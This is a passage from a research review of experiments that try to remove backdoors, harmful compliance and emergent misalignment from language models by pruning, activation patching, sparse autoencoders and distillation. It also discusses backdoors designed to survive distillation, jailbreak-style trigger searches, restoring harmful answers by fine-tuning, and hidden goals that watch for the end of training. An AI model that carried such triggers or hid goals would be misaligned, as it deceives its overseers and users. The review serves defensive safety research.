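To test whether the choice of weights mattered, the researchers pruned random weights that matched the originals in number, size and position in the network's components. This changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. They also kept the top-ranked weights and pruned an equal number from the next ranks. This reduced harmfulness less than pruning the top-ranked weights had, and in Llama it damaged instruction-following more.

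The third control was the attempt, mentioned earlier, to separate factual knowledge. It used 1,000 trivia questions in place of the harmful requests. As trivia accuracy fell, the ability to give harmful answers fell roughly linearly with it.

This is a useful check, but the comparison is uneven. A harmful answer needs facts, and the classifier gives low scores to answers without specific information, so removing factual knowledge should lower the harmfulness score however the network is organised. Answering trivia questions, by contrast, doesn't require knowing how to make malware. A narrow, harmless skill, such as writing recipes, would have been a closer match. If the method could remove that skill as cleanly, separability would be less specific to harmful answers than it appears.

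A behaviour can be separable even when its weights are scattered across the network. The researchers searched for a short run of consecutive layers in which pruning would work as well as pruning the whole network. For refusal, they found one in every model, covering five to seven layers, or 11 to 16 percent of the depth. For harmful answers, no range shorter than half the network was enough in Llama, and even half was not enough in either Qwen model. Someone who inspected one layer at a time might never find a behaviour spread this widely.

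### Separability that comes from training

Harmful answers were much easier to separate in models that had had safety training. In Llama-3.1-8B, pruning could remove 92 percent of the harmfulness from the finished chat model while lowering trivia accuracy by at most 0.05. Under the same limit, it could remove 48 percent from the base model, which has learned only to continue text.

OLMo-3-7B can be studied more closely because its developers published versions from successive stages of training. The table gives the largest percentage of harmfulness that pruning removed without lowering trivia accuracy by more than 0.10.

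| Stage of training | With prefilling | With prefilling and refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1 | – |
| Mid-training | 54.7 | – |
| Training on long texts | 77.6 | – |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 82.4 | 38.5 |
| Preference training | 98.0 | 94.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 95.6 |

The last column shows how much of the effect came from refusals. After fine-tuning on example answers, pruning mostly made the model refuse more, and the benefit shrank by more than half when refusals were disabled. After preference training, in which the model learns to favour better answers over worse ones, pruning damaged the model's ability to write harmful answers even when refusals were disabled. An allowance of 0.10 is large for models that started between 0.33 and 0.45, but with an allowance of 0.05, pruning still removed 83 percent after preference training and 73 percent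 after reinforcement learning.

Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training, fits the pattern. With refusals disabled, pruning removed only 40 percent of its harmfulness, with a performance loss of up to 0.10. The base Qwen models refused many requests, which suggests that their pretraining data included some safety examples. This could explain why they appear to break the pattern, with harmful answers already highly separable. Separability also increased with size among Qwen chat models. The behaviour was inseparable at 1.5 billion parameters, separable with a significant performance loss at 7 billion, and most separable at 14 and 32 billion.

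Orgad and colleagues think that safety training concentrates the mechanisms critical to generating harmful content in a small set of weights. They acknowledge that the stages of OLMo's training also differed in other ways, so only a controlled experiment could identify the cause. If they are right, how separable a behaviour is depends on its training history as well as on what the behaviour is. Safety training repeatedly discouraged harmful answers but not others, which trained the network to distinguish them. A hidden goal that never appeared in the model's outputs during training would not have been singled out in this way, and might remain as entangled with the model's other behaviours as harmful answers are in a base model.

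### What the pruned models could still do

After pruning, the models could still explain why a request was harmful when given the opening of an answer, but their explanations were worse. On a five-point scale, scores fell from 4.6 to 4.2 for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for Qwen2.5-14B. The pruned models could also still recognise harmful requests, but Llama wrongly called 32 percent of harmless requests harmful, up from 2 percent before pruning.

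Fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples also largely restored the ability to write harmful answers, although some of the new answers looked harmful but had no usable content. Pruning had evidently broken a step in producing the answers but left most of what they require intact.

The researchers acknowledge that the pruned weights are necessary but not sufficient for the behaviour. It declines when those weights are removed, but a model that keeps only those weights can't do anything. Harmful answers also depend on the weights used for general language, which the subtraction deliberately excluded from pruning.

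Harmful compliance is a response to a user's request, not a hidden goal, and developers know about it, train against it and can collect examples. Nobody could score weights this way for a hidden goal until it had appeared in the model's behaviour. The results establish that a complex behaviour can depend on a small set of weights that most other tasks don't need, but not that an objective the model pursues by itself would be arranged like that.

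One of the experiments studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad advice makes it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. This is closer to a behaviour that nobody intended. The researchers used three sets of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and finance. For each, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples, collected the copy's answers to 1,000 other prompts, and used those answers to score the weights of the original. They then pruned the original and gave it the same fine-tuning.

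The pruned models learned the bad advice as well as unpruned ones, but the bad behaviour spread much less to other subjects. After training on bad medical advice, for example, an unpruned Qwen model suggested that a user who was fed up with their husband should steal from him, while the pruned one suggested couples therapy. Pruning weights chosen with one set of bad advice often limited the spread from another set too. Pruning random weights didn't limit the spread, and pruning the weights for harmful answers did so only occasionally, so harmful answers and the spread of bad behaviour seem to use largely different weights.

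The researchers cut the weights before the misalignment developed. The result shows that the spread of misalignment normally depends on particular weights, and that the network did not find an equally good substitute for them during a short fine-tuning run. It doesn't show that the same cut would remove misalignment already in place. The method also needed a misaligned copy of the model to learn from, which a developer worried about an unknown goal would not have.

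### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

A defender facing a planted backdoor usually has no examples of the trigger either. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents DeCNIP, a method that searches for a short string that makes the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones, then uses that string as a stand-in for the trigger.

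The search starts with three exclamation marks and repeatedly swaps in tokens (words or pieces of words) that bring the model's output on harmful requests closer to its output on harmless ones. Most of the strings it found were gibberish unrelated to the real triggers, but they worked about as well. In backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strings found by the search succeeded 81.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 81.1 percent for the real triggers.

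DeCNIP then compares each neuron's average activity on two sets of prompts. The first contains harmful requests with the stand-in, and the second mixes harmless requests with harmful ones that lack the stand-in. In Llama-3.1, it selects a neuron if the stand-in raises its activity by more than 1.5 units and by more than 25 percent. In some parts of the network, it also selects neurons whose activity changes sign between the two sets. It then multiplies the weights of the selected neurons, about 0.1 percent of the total, by a small number instead of deleting the neurons.

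Across five models and four kinds of attack, DeCNIP reduced the average attack success rate from 65.2 percent to 2.9 percent with stand-in triggers and 2.5 percent with the real ones. The rate was 29.9 percent after ordinary pruning, 22.6 percent after fine-tuning on safety data and 52.3 percent after 4-bit quantization. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, DeCNIP reduced the rate from 56.5 to 7.3 percent. On tests of conversation, coding and everyday instructions, the models kept about 97 percent of their performance on average.

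These figures imply an H close to zero and a U close to 1, so the backdoors were separable, but they probably did not have their own neurons. The selection rule can pick neurons that are already active on ordinary prompts, and when Li and colleagues scaled the selected neurons down almost to zero, the models' general performance collapsed. Evidently the models also used these neurons for ordinary tasks, and the backdoors depended on the neurons being unusually active. Liu and colleagues had suggested that backdoors and ordinary behaviour share neurons in this way in image classifiers.

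The size of the multiplier therefore matters a great deal, but the paper gives it as 0.01 in the list of settings and 0.1 in the discussion of what worked best. The method also depends on the real trigger more than it sounds, because it accepts a stand-in string only if the string reaches 90 percent of the real trigger's success rate. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could not calculate that rate.

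Some of the stand-in strings might work on a model without any backdoor, because the search is adapted from a technique for jailbreaking ordinary chat models. If so, DeCNIP might be strengthening refusals in general, which would stop the real triggers too. Running the search on an untampered copy would help to settle this. So would testing with harmless questions on sensitive subjects, since refusals rose sharply on the finance questions but the rise did not show up on standard benchmarks.

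### Following a trigger through the network

Three studies of the Gaperon models show how a signal gets from the trigger to the payload, which none of the methods above does. These models, described earlier, switch language after a Latin phrase ("Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" for French). Researchers in Paris planted the backdoors during pretraining.

The main tool is activation patching, which copies one component's activity from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes to match. Lasnier and colleagues ran the model on English passages with the real trigger, and again with a made-up Latin phrase of the same length instead. They copied the average output of a single attention head from the runs with the trigger into the runs with the made-up phrase. If this made the first word of the French continuation more likely, that head carried information about the trigger.

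They repeated the procedure without a trigger, comparing passages in French with the same passages in English. This identified the heads the model normally uses to choose its output language. For each language and model size, they compared the ten most important trigger heads with the ten most important language heads.

The measure of overlap was the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. If two lists of ten share *x* heads, they contain 20 − *x* different heads in total, so

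J = *x* / (20 − *x*), which gives *x* = 20J / (1 + J)

The reported values ranged from 0.18 (3/17) to 0.43 (6/14), corresponding to the three to six shared heads mentioned earlier. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the lists shared five heads for French and six for German. The probability of sharing five heads by chance is below one in a million.

The shared heads also produced similar outputs in the two situations. For the most important shared head in each model, the researchers compared the direction of its output after the trigger and after natural text in the same language. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the values were between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, at 0.13.

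Removing the shared heads made German text harder for the model to predict, with or without the trigger, as expected if both cases depend on those heads. But it had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to produce it. A component can therefore be important in a patching experiment and still be dispensable.

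The overlap is also partial. Depending on the case, between four and seven of the ten leading trigger heads were not among the leading language heads. A count of shared heads also ignores how much each one contributes. Because the method ranks heads by their effect on the next word, it may favour those near the output, where any process that produces French must end. The overlap is therefore weaker evidence about how the model recognises the trigger than about how it produces French.

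### The signal's path through the middle layers

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail. They measured how strongly the model favoured a set of French words over a set of English ones, and expressed the effect of patching as

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (triggered − corrupted)

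where the corrupted run replaces the trigger with noise. The median preference for French was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. If patching one component raised the preference from −0.9 to 3.1, recovery would be 4.0/6.4, or about 62 percent.

Recognition of the trigger phrase happens in layers 3 to 7 of 32, where attention heads combine information from the phrase's tokens at the position of the last one. The effect was spread across many heads, with none accounting for more than about 3 percent and the top ten together accounting for 20 to 25 percent. Changing the order of the three words hardly mattered, except that reversing them lowered the success rate from 99 to 70 percent. Scrambling the tokens within and between words almost always stopped the trigger from working.

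From there the signal travels through the middle layers in a form unlike the model's usual representation of French. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal activity whether a text was French or English. These identified natural French at every layer. After the trigger, they mostly classified the activity as English through the middle and later layers, and as French only at the very end. The signal was still present at every layer, because corrupting the last trigger position at any of them stopped the switch to French.

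The final layer's MLP, its block of ordinary neurons, then turns this signal into a preference for French words. It accounted for about 62 percent of the effect, roughly three times as much as any other component. According to Kulumba and colleagues, it handles the signal from the trigger the same way it handles the signal from natural French.

The researchers describe the middle stage as a detour through a subspace (a set of directions in the model's internal activity) at right angles to the model's ordinary representation of language. The evidence for the right angle is weaker than the evidence for the detour. When the researchers tried to measure the angle directly, they found that the model had no stable direction for French in layers 16 to 29, so they had nothing to compare the signal with.

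The classifiers may also have detected the language of the text so far, not the language the model was about to produce. They were trained on texts that were entirely French or entirely English, whereas a triggered prompt is English text whose continuation will be French. A classifier that detects the language of the text so far would correctly label that prompt English. An ordinary request to translate into French might get the same label, in which case the detour would be part of how the model normally changes language. Testing the classifiers on such requests would show whether it is.

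### Features that detect the trigger and features that control it

Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. They looked for features that were active at the end of a trigger but not during translation requests or ordinary text, then set those features to zero.

The table shows what happened to the French trigger in four cases. A feature would have a detection score of 1 if it was active on every triggered prompt and on no others. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. All the features came from autoencoders whose training data included extra examples of the trigger.

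| Where the features were | Best detection score | Triggered prompts continued in French, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, attention | 1.00 | 97% → 100% |
| Layer 15, MLP | 1.00 | 100% → 98% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 0.999 | 82% → 3% |
| Layer 31, residual stream | 0.32 | 71% → 77% |

The attention and MLP features that detected the trigger well had almost no control over the switch, but features in the residual stream halfway through the network controlled it almost completely. Removing features there cut the rate of the German switch from 92 percent to zero. By the last layer, the signal had apparently become an ordinary preference for French, and removing the features there changed nothing. A defender who edits the feature that best detects the trigger could therefore easily choose one with little or no effect on the switch.

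In the autoencoder behind the two strongest results, the same feature was the best detector for both languages. The two triggers shared features in 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared in the 8-billion-parameter model, but shared none in the smaller model. The larger model may therefore have something like a general signal that a trigger has appeared, with other features determining which language follows.

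Since an ordinary English prompt rarely continues in French, H for the French backdoor was around 0.04 after the removal. U is unknown, because the researchers checked whether the triggered prompts went back to English (89 percent did) but not whether the model could still translate, answer questions or write French when asked. The autoencoder also alters the model before anyone removes a feature. In some versions, rewriting the activity alone stopped the French switch, and the researchers excluded those versions from their measurements.

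An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have a harder time. When Antoun and colleagues trained the autoencoders on text without triggers, they still found features that could turn English prompts into French or German. But they needed triggered prompts to choose the features, and in the best usable results, 39 percent of triggered prompts still switched to each language after they removed features.

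### A separate route into shared machinery

The Gaperon studies support the mixed case from the start of this report, though the evidence for its two parts is not equally strong. The output end is shared, since the trigger uses several of the heads that normally select a language, and the final layer turns the trigger's signal into French much as it does for natural text. The route to that point is more distinct. It contains features that are active after the trigger but not during translation, and removing them stops the switch to French. However, the route shares its position and residual stream with the rest of the text, and corrupting that position can reduce the model's output to nonsense.

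The evidence is also narrow, since all three studies come from the same group and test one kind of payload on one family of models. These models constantly switch to French, so the trigger could connect to an ability that was already well developed. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work in the same way. The other experiments also suggest that hidden behaviours overlap with ordinary abilities, since DeCNIP weakened backdoors through neurons that the models also needed, and a few examples restored the harmful answers that pruning had removed.

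The mixed account predicts that pruning the output end will reduce H and U together, at least if U includes the ability that the payload uses. For the French backdoor, U therefore has to include a test of French. If U were measured only in English, the backdoor would look separable even when pruning had destroyed the model's French.

Cutting the recognition stage should do less damage, but deleting a few heads would have little effect if no head contributes more than 3 percent. H should then fall gradually as more heads are removed. Removing the right direction in the middle layers should work best, as it did in the toy network with three features and two neurons. Pruning without examples could still succeed if some weights respond only to the trigger's signal, which may be why Wanda weakened the refusal backdoors in *BackdoorLLM*.

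None of the three studies pruned weights, so these predictions remain untested in Gaperon. The scoring method of Orgad and colleagues could test them directly. A researcher would score weights by their importance to triggered French continuations, then exclude from pruning those that also matter for natural French. If the mixed account is right, this should exclude most of the output machinery, and pruning the remaining high-scoring weights should stop the triggered switch to French without damaging the model's natural French. If the backdoor survives or natural French suffers, the route is less distinct than it appears.

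Even a successful cut would leave the payload working. Another trigger could connect to it, or a little fine-tuning could reconnect the old one. That may be acceptable for a planted backdoor, because the defender only wants to disable a particular phrase. A hidden goal is harder to disable this way. A model that looks for signs that training is over might rely on the same general understanding of dates, users and circumstances that it needs for ordinary answers. Recognition, like the payload, would then be shared with ordinary behaviour, leaving only the link between them to remove.

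## Distillation experiments: what a student model inherits

Pruning and targeted removal modify the network that contains the hidden behaviour, whereas distillation trains a student only on the teacher's outputs. The student can therefore inherit a hidden behaviour only if those outputs carry some trace of it. The behaviour's location inside the teacher matters much less, so a student can lose a behaviour that shared every weight with the intended task or inherit one that had its own neurons.

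### Same outputs, different weights

A useful test case is the small classifier in which deleting weights could not remove the backdoor without ruining the task. It computes 2*u* − *v* from two neurons, *u* = *a* + *b* and *v* = *a* − *b*. The right answer is the sign of *a*, and *b* is 0 on ordinary inputs and 1 on stamped ones.

Suppose a student of the same size computes *p*u + *q*v and learns to match the teacher's output on ordinary inputs. Its output is

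(*p* + *q*)*a* + (*p* − *q*)*b*

Since *b* is always 0 in training, *u* and *v* are equal, and every training step changes *p* and *q* by the same amount. Training brings *p* + *q* to 1 but never changes *p* − *q*, the weight on *b*, so what happens to the backdoor depends entirely on the student's initial weights. The last column assumes that *a* is spread evenly between −1 and 1.

| Student's starting weights | *p*, *q* at the start | Output after training | Stamped inputs with negative *a* that it gets wrong |
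|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the teacher's | 2, −1 | *a* + 3*b* | 100% |
| Small random values | 0.1, −0.1 | *a* + 0.2*b* | 20% |
| The teacher's, shrunk by 80% | 0.4, −0.2 | *a* + 0.6*b* | 60% |

All three students have the same capacity and match the teacher perfectly on ordinary inputs. The fresh student loses most of a backdoor that pruning could not affect, because its training data contained no reference to *b*.

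Some student models start from random weights, but most start from a pretrained language model, which may be the same one that was fine-tuned to make the teacher.

### A trace that sampled text can miss

Students also differ in how much of the teacher's output they see. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, distinguish training on text that the teacher has written from training on its probabilities for every possible next word. If *q*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for the word *w* and π(*w*) is the student's, the loss at one position is

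L = −Σ *q*(*w*) log π(*w*)

summed over the vocabulary. With text, the student never sees *q*. It treats the word the teacher happened to write as having probability 1 and every other word as having probability 0.

The difference matters for the date model, which complies with harmful requests when the prompt mentions 2027. Suppose the model begins refusals with "I" and compliant answers with "Sure", and the part of it that recognises 2027 also responds weakly to other dates.

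| Harmful request containing | "Sure", untampered model | "Sure", date model | Chance that 20 sampled answers are all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date | 0.001 | 0.001 | 98% |
| "The year is 2025" | 0.001 | 0.003 | 94% |
| "The year is 2026" | 0.001 | 0.010 | 82% |

Someone who collects 20 answers to each kind of prompt has about a 75 percent chance of getting 60 refusals and no sign that the teacher is unusual. But the teacher's probabilities show, on every prompt, that "Sure" becomes more likely as the date approaches 2027.

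The two kinds of training can push the student in opposite directions. Each step changes a word's score in proportion to *q* − π. If the student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.001 on a 2026 prompt, training on probabilities raises its score, since 0.010 − 0.001 is positive. Training on a sampled refusal lowers it, since 0 − 0.001 is negative. Over enough samples the two agree on average, because one answer in a hundred would begin with "Sure". But text is a noisy version of the same signal, so a weak trace takes far more data to transmit through text than through probabilities. This calculation doesn't show whether the student would extend the pattern to 2027, which depends on how it generalises.

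### Unlearning, then distilling

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compared starting points in language models. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the ability to remove. The ideal result was a model of the same design trained only on the English. They also ran an arithmetic version with 300-million-parameter models, where the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

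The researchers then trained two students to match the ideal model's probabilities on both English and Korean text. One started from the bilingual model and the other from random weights, and both matched almost exactly. Next, the researchers trained each student on Korean for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and keeping the one that recovered the most Korean. The student that started from the bilingual model learned Korean quickly. The one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the ideal model, which had never learned Korean. The arithmetic models showed the same pattern.

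So behavioural tests alone would not distinguish two networks that give practically identical outputs, even though one of them can still hold most of what it needs for the unwanted ability.

In practice nobody has the ideal model to copy, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model that had gone through unlearning. The best of their three unlearning methods cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87 to 1 percent, and on addition and subtraction from 88 to 80. A little retraining undoes this sort of forgetting, and 4-bit rounding sometimes does too. When the researchers distilled the unlearned models into randomly initialized students, relearning became much slower, in some cases nearly as slow as in the ideal model. The benefit was smaller where the unlearning had gone badly. One method left the arithmetic teacher with 7 percent accuracy on the unwanted skills and only 62 percent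 on the wanted ones, and its student relearned faster than the other students.

These students were exactly as large as their teachers, so limited capacity can't explain what they lost. Neither can missing inputs, since half the text in the language experiment was Korean. But the unlearned teacher's outputs on that text gave the student nothing useful to learn.

Training from random weights is expensive, and the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and using it as its own student. They set the student's starting weights to

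θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αβN

where θ₀ is the unlearned model, N is random noise and β, usually 0.1, sets its size. An α of 0 leaves the model intact and an α of 1 erases it. As α rose from 0.1 to 0.8, the students resisted relearning better and took longer to regain their wanted abilities. For Korean an α of 0.2 already made a noticeable difference, but multiplication and division needed at least 0.55. At the strongest settings the method matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. Shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked, as in the last row of the classifier's table.

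The method was less convincing on Gemma-2-2B, a finished model from Google, where the target was hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. The table shows the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, after damage and repair. U is calculated using a chance score of 0.25.

| α | MMLU | U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

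At an α of 0.6, which worked well for the small models, the larger model lost all of the ability that the exam measures. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training. That explanation is plausible, but the method remains unproven at this scale.

### Backdoors when the trigger is missing from the data

Unlearning removes an ability from the teacher's outputs before the student sees them. A backdoor doesn't have to be removed this way, because it doesn't show in the outputs unless the prompt contains the trigger. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six Llama-2 models with existing backdoors, five of them from *BackdoorLLM*, into an untampered Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. The students learned from the teachers' probabilities on a standard set of instructions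 in which the triggers were rare or absent.

The teachers complied with between 10 and 93 percent of triggered harmful requests, and the students with less than 6 percent. In the teacher with the strongest backdoor, compliance was 93.3 percent with the trigger and 12.7 percent without it. In its student, the rates were 2.0 and 1.3 percent, which gives an H of 0.01. The student was as big as the teacher, so it could have held the backdoor. De Muri and colleagues also showed that an attacker who anticipates distillation can design a backdoor to survive it.

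*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) directly compared training students on text with training them on probabilities. The teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B, refused almost every request that contained the trigger. Each teacher had one student of the same size and one smaller student, Qwen3-0.6B or Gemma-2B. The students trained on 3,000 prompts, either ordinary questions or lists of numbers to continue. They learned from either the teacher's sampled answers or its probabilities for the 1,000 most likely words at each position in those same answers.

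Averaged over four triggers, students that learned from text refused 1.7 percent of triggered requests. They refused 2.2 percent before distillation, so learning from text transmitted nothing measurable. Students that learned from probabilities refused 20.5 percent. The table shows the results with ordinary questions for two of the triggers, a made-up word and the strongest case, which was designed to survive distillation.

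| Student | Designed trigger: text | Designed trigger: probabilities | H, from probabilities | Made-up word: probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (same size as teacher) | 3.0% | 69.0% | 0.68 | 16.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (smaller) | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.16 | 11.0% |
| Gemma-4B (same size as teacher) | 1.5% | 85.5% | 0.84 | 41.5% |
| Gemma-2B (smaller) | 0.0% | 56.5% | 0.52 | 17.0% |

The students never reproduced the teacher's exact refusal sentence. Some of their refusals cited the trigger as the problem, for instance by objecting that a made-up word was not valid in a database query. In many others, the student claimed not to understand the question, especially with the designed trigger, which leaves a prompt ungrammatical. Such students may have learned to refuse odd-looking prompts in general. Mansurov and colleagues compared triggered prompts with clean ones but not with prompts containing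 some other oddity, so their results can't show how specific the inherited backdoor was to the trigger. They also ran most configurations only once.

The same study found that text does transmit broader properties. The researchers trained teachers on a multiple-choice science exam, ARC-Challenge, and had them answer unrelated questions. Qwen3-0.6B improved from 50.0 to 57.3 percent on unseen exam questions after training on those answers, but scored 49.2 after training on an untrained teacher's answers. Some of the gain could come from a habit of answering multiple-choice questions, since the teachers had practised that format. On a harder exam, GPQA, training on number lists from the exam-trained teacher gave a score 1.5 points higher than training on lists from the untrained one, a difference of three questions out of 198. Training that changes a teacher's behaviour widely still seems to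 leave traces in its ordinary text, while a narrow conditional rule may not. A hidden goal could be more like the wide change than the narrow rule.

### When the data contains the trigger

In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) deliberately included the trigger in the distillation data. They backdoored Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B to refuse when a prompt contained the string "tq", either at a random point or at the end. They then distilled each teacher into a smaller student from the same family, with 0.5 billion parameters for Qwen and 1 billion for the others. Of the 3,000 prompts, 150 contained the trigger.

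To measure how specific each backdoor was, the researchers also tested six other two-letter strings. They defined selectivity as the refusal rate with "tq" minus the average refusal rate with the other strings. They also trained control students without a teacher, on the same prompts. The 150 triggered prompts were paired with the fixed refusal and the rest with human-written answers. The figures are averages over three runs.

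| Family | Position of "tq" | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | End | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama | End | 0.294 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma | End | 0.866 | 0.805 | 0.771 |
| Qwen | Random | 0.450 | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Llama | Random | 0.612 | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Gemma | Random | 0.858 | 0.537 | 0.098 |

The Llama result for a trigger at the end shows how misleading H can be here. The distilled student refused 96.9 percent of triggered prompts and almost no clean ones, so H is 0.97, which suggests that the student inherited the whole backdoor from its teacher. But a student trained without a teacher did nearly as well, so the 150 examples were enough to teach the backdoor. The distilled student also distinguished prompts with "tq" from those without it much more sharply than its teacher had.

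The Gemma results are further evidence that students learn their own version of the trigger response. Teachers trained to refuse prompts ending in "tq" also refused 44 to 89 percent of prompts with "tq" in the middle. Their students refused only 10 to 14 percent of those prompts, so they did not copy the teachers' broader response.

The teacher did matter for Qwen and for triggers at random positions. With the trigger at the end, a Qwen student trained only on the teacher's text reached a selectivity of 0.398, most of the way from 0.013 to 0.513. The triggered examples were identical in the text-only and no-teacher data, so the clean answers must have made the difference. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a related model's prose is easier to fit than human writing, which may leave the small student more capacity for the few poisoned examples. This is one of the few hints that a hidden behaviour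 and an ordinary task compete for capacity during training, but they did not test the explanation.

Removing the triggered prompts altogether reduced selectivity to within 0.004 of zero in every family. With 60 triggered prompts instead of 150, the Qwen students also learned almost nothing from a trigger at the end.

Probabilities can lose some of their advantage over text in passing on a backdoor if the training data contains the trigger. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor passed through text nearly as well as through probabilities when teacher and student were the same size and a small share of prompts contained the trigger. The transfer was stronger when the student wrote the answers and the teacher scored them. It nearly vanished when the researchers averaged away the difference between the teacher's probabilities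 on triggered and clean prompts, which shows that the student had been copying that difference.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) named subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and train a student on about 10,000 of the rest. After training, the student names cats far more often when asked for its favourite animal.

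In the original experiments, the student picked up the teacher's trait when both came from the same base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a reason. Suppose that raising one particular weight makes a model love cats and also happens to make it produce the number 412 slightly more often. A student with the same starting weights has the same accidental connection, so training it to match the extra 412s can raise that weight and make the student love cats too. In an unrelated network, other weights would produce 412.

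*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the transfer of traits from teacher to student depends on the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different words, and that hiding those positions from the student mostly stops the transfer. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually take tens of thousands of examples. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student learns a single direction in its internal activity that reproduces the teacher's shift.

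A backdoor is conditional, unlike a preference for cats, which is always present. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a student could also inherit conditional behavior. They trained a teacher to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student from the same base model on 90,000 number lists containing no names or French. The student answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and none of those with men's names. The figure was 20.2 percent for names the teacher had not trained on.

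That student learned from probabilities. A version that used sampled text needed 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many, although the two versions also used different teachers. In another experiment, the teacher learned an arbitrary mathematical function, and the researchers measured how much of the variation in the function's values a student could predict after training on unrelated text. A student trained on probabilities predicted 38 percent of the variation, while one trained on sampled text predicted none, though it learned to answer in the right format. Both results fit the date example, where a weak trace appeared in every set of probabilities but rarely in a sample.

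Later researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues trained students through small add-on matrices and varied their rank, which sets how much the matrices can express. One student's preference for wolves rose from 1 percent at rank 2 to 50 percent at rank 32, then fell to 10 percent at rank 512, close to its starting level of 9 percent. The preference also fell to 13 percent when they tested the student without the system prompt used in training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

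Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer when all the weights were trained at a suitable learning rate. They also found it between models that shared neither starting weights nor training data, though it was usually much weaker. In their number-list experiments with Pythia, a family of small open models, 97 percent of students distilled from their own base model ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, typically by 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19 percent of students did, typically by less than one point.

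### Student size and missing triggers

None of these experiments supports the idea that a smaller student loses a backdoor because it has no room for it. The students of De Muri and colleagues lost their backdoors at full size, so leaving triggers out of the distillation data is enough to cause the loss. Small students can also inherit backdoors. In three of the four pairs of models that Fu and colleagues tested, the student was a third of the teacher's size or less, and these students reliably acquired backdoors from data with a few triggers in it.

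Mansurov and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of student size, since their larger and smaller students saw the same data and the larger ones inherited far more. But each larger student also began as the same base model as its teacher, while the smaller ones began with different weights. Subliminal learning shows how much shared starting weights can help, so the drop from 69 to 19 percent in Qwen could come from size, starting weights, or both.

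Experiments by Tang and colleagues give some reason to suspect that a student's starting point affects what it inherits. Their smallest model, with 160 million parameters, acquired little of a preference for bears from any of the larger Pythia models. It had the capacity for the preference, since it readily acquired it from a teacher of the same kind. It also passed the preference to every larger model up to 2.8 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't determine how well a model transmits or acquires a trait.

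Sumit and colleagues varied the number of triggered prompts, but their model families also differed in size, compression ratio and earlier training, and they decline to attribute Qwen's dependence on its teacher to capacity. In their only comparison of sizes within a family, a single run with Llama students of 1 and 3 billion parameters, the larger student's refusals rose more when the trigger was present but were less specific to it. No study here varies student size and trigger exposure together from comparable starting points.

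We learn a little more when a backdoor survives distillation than when it is lost. If a student picks up the backdoor from data without its trigger, the weights behind it must also affect the teacher's ordinary outputs, so the backdoor can't be completely isolated. But that effect can be tiny. In the date example, the recogniser might be a few neurons that respond faintly to 2026. An engineer could delete them with almost no effect on the teacher's other behaviour, which makes the backdoor separable, but their faint response could still be enough to pass the backdoor to a student.

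## Training experiments: does a smaller model resist hidden behaviours?

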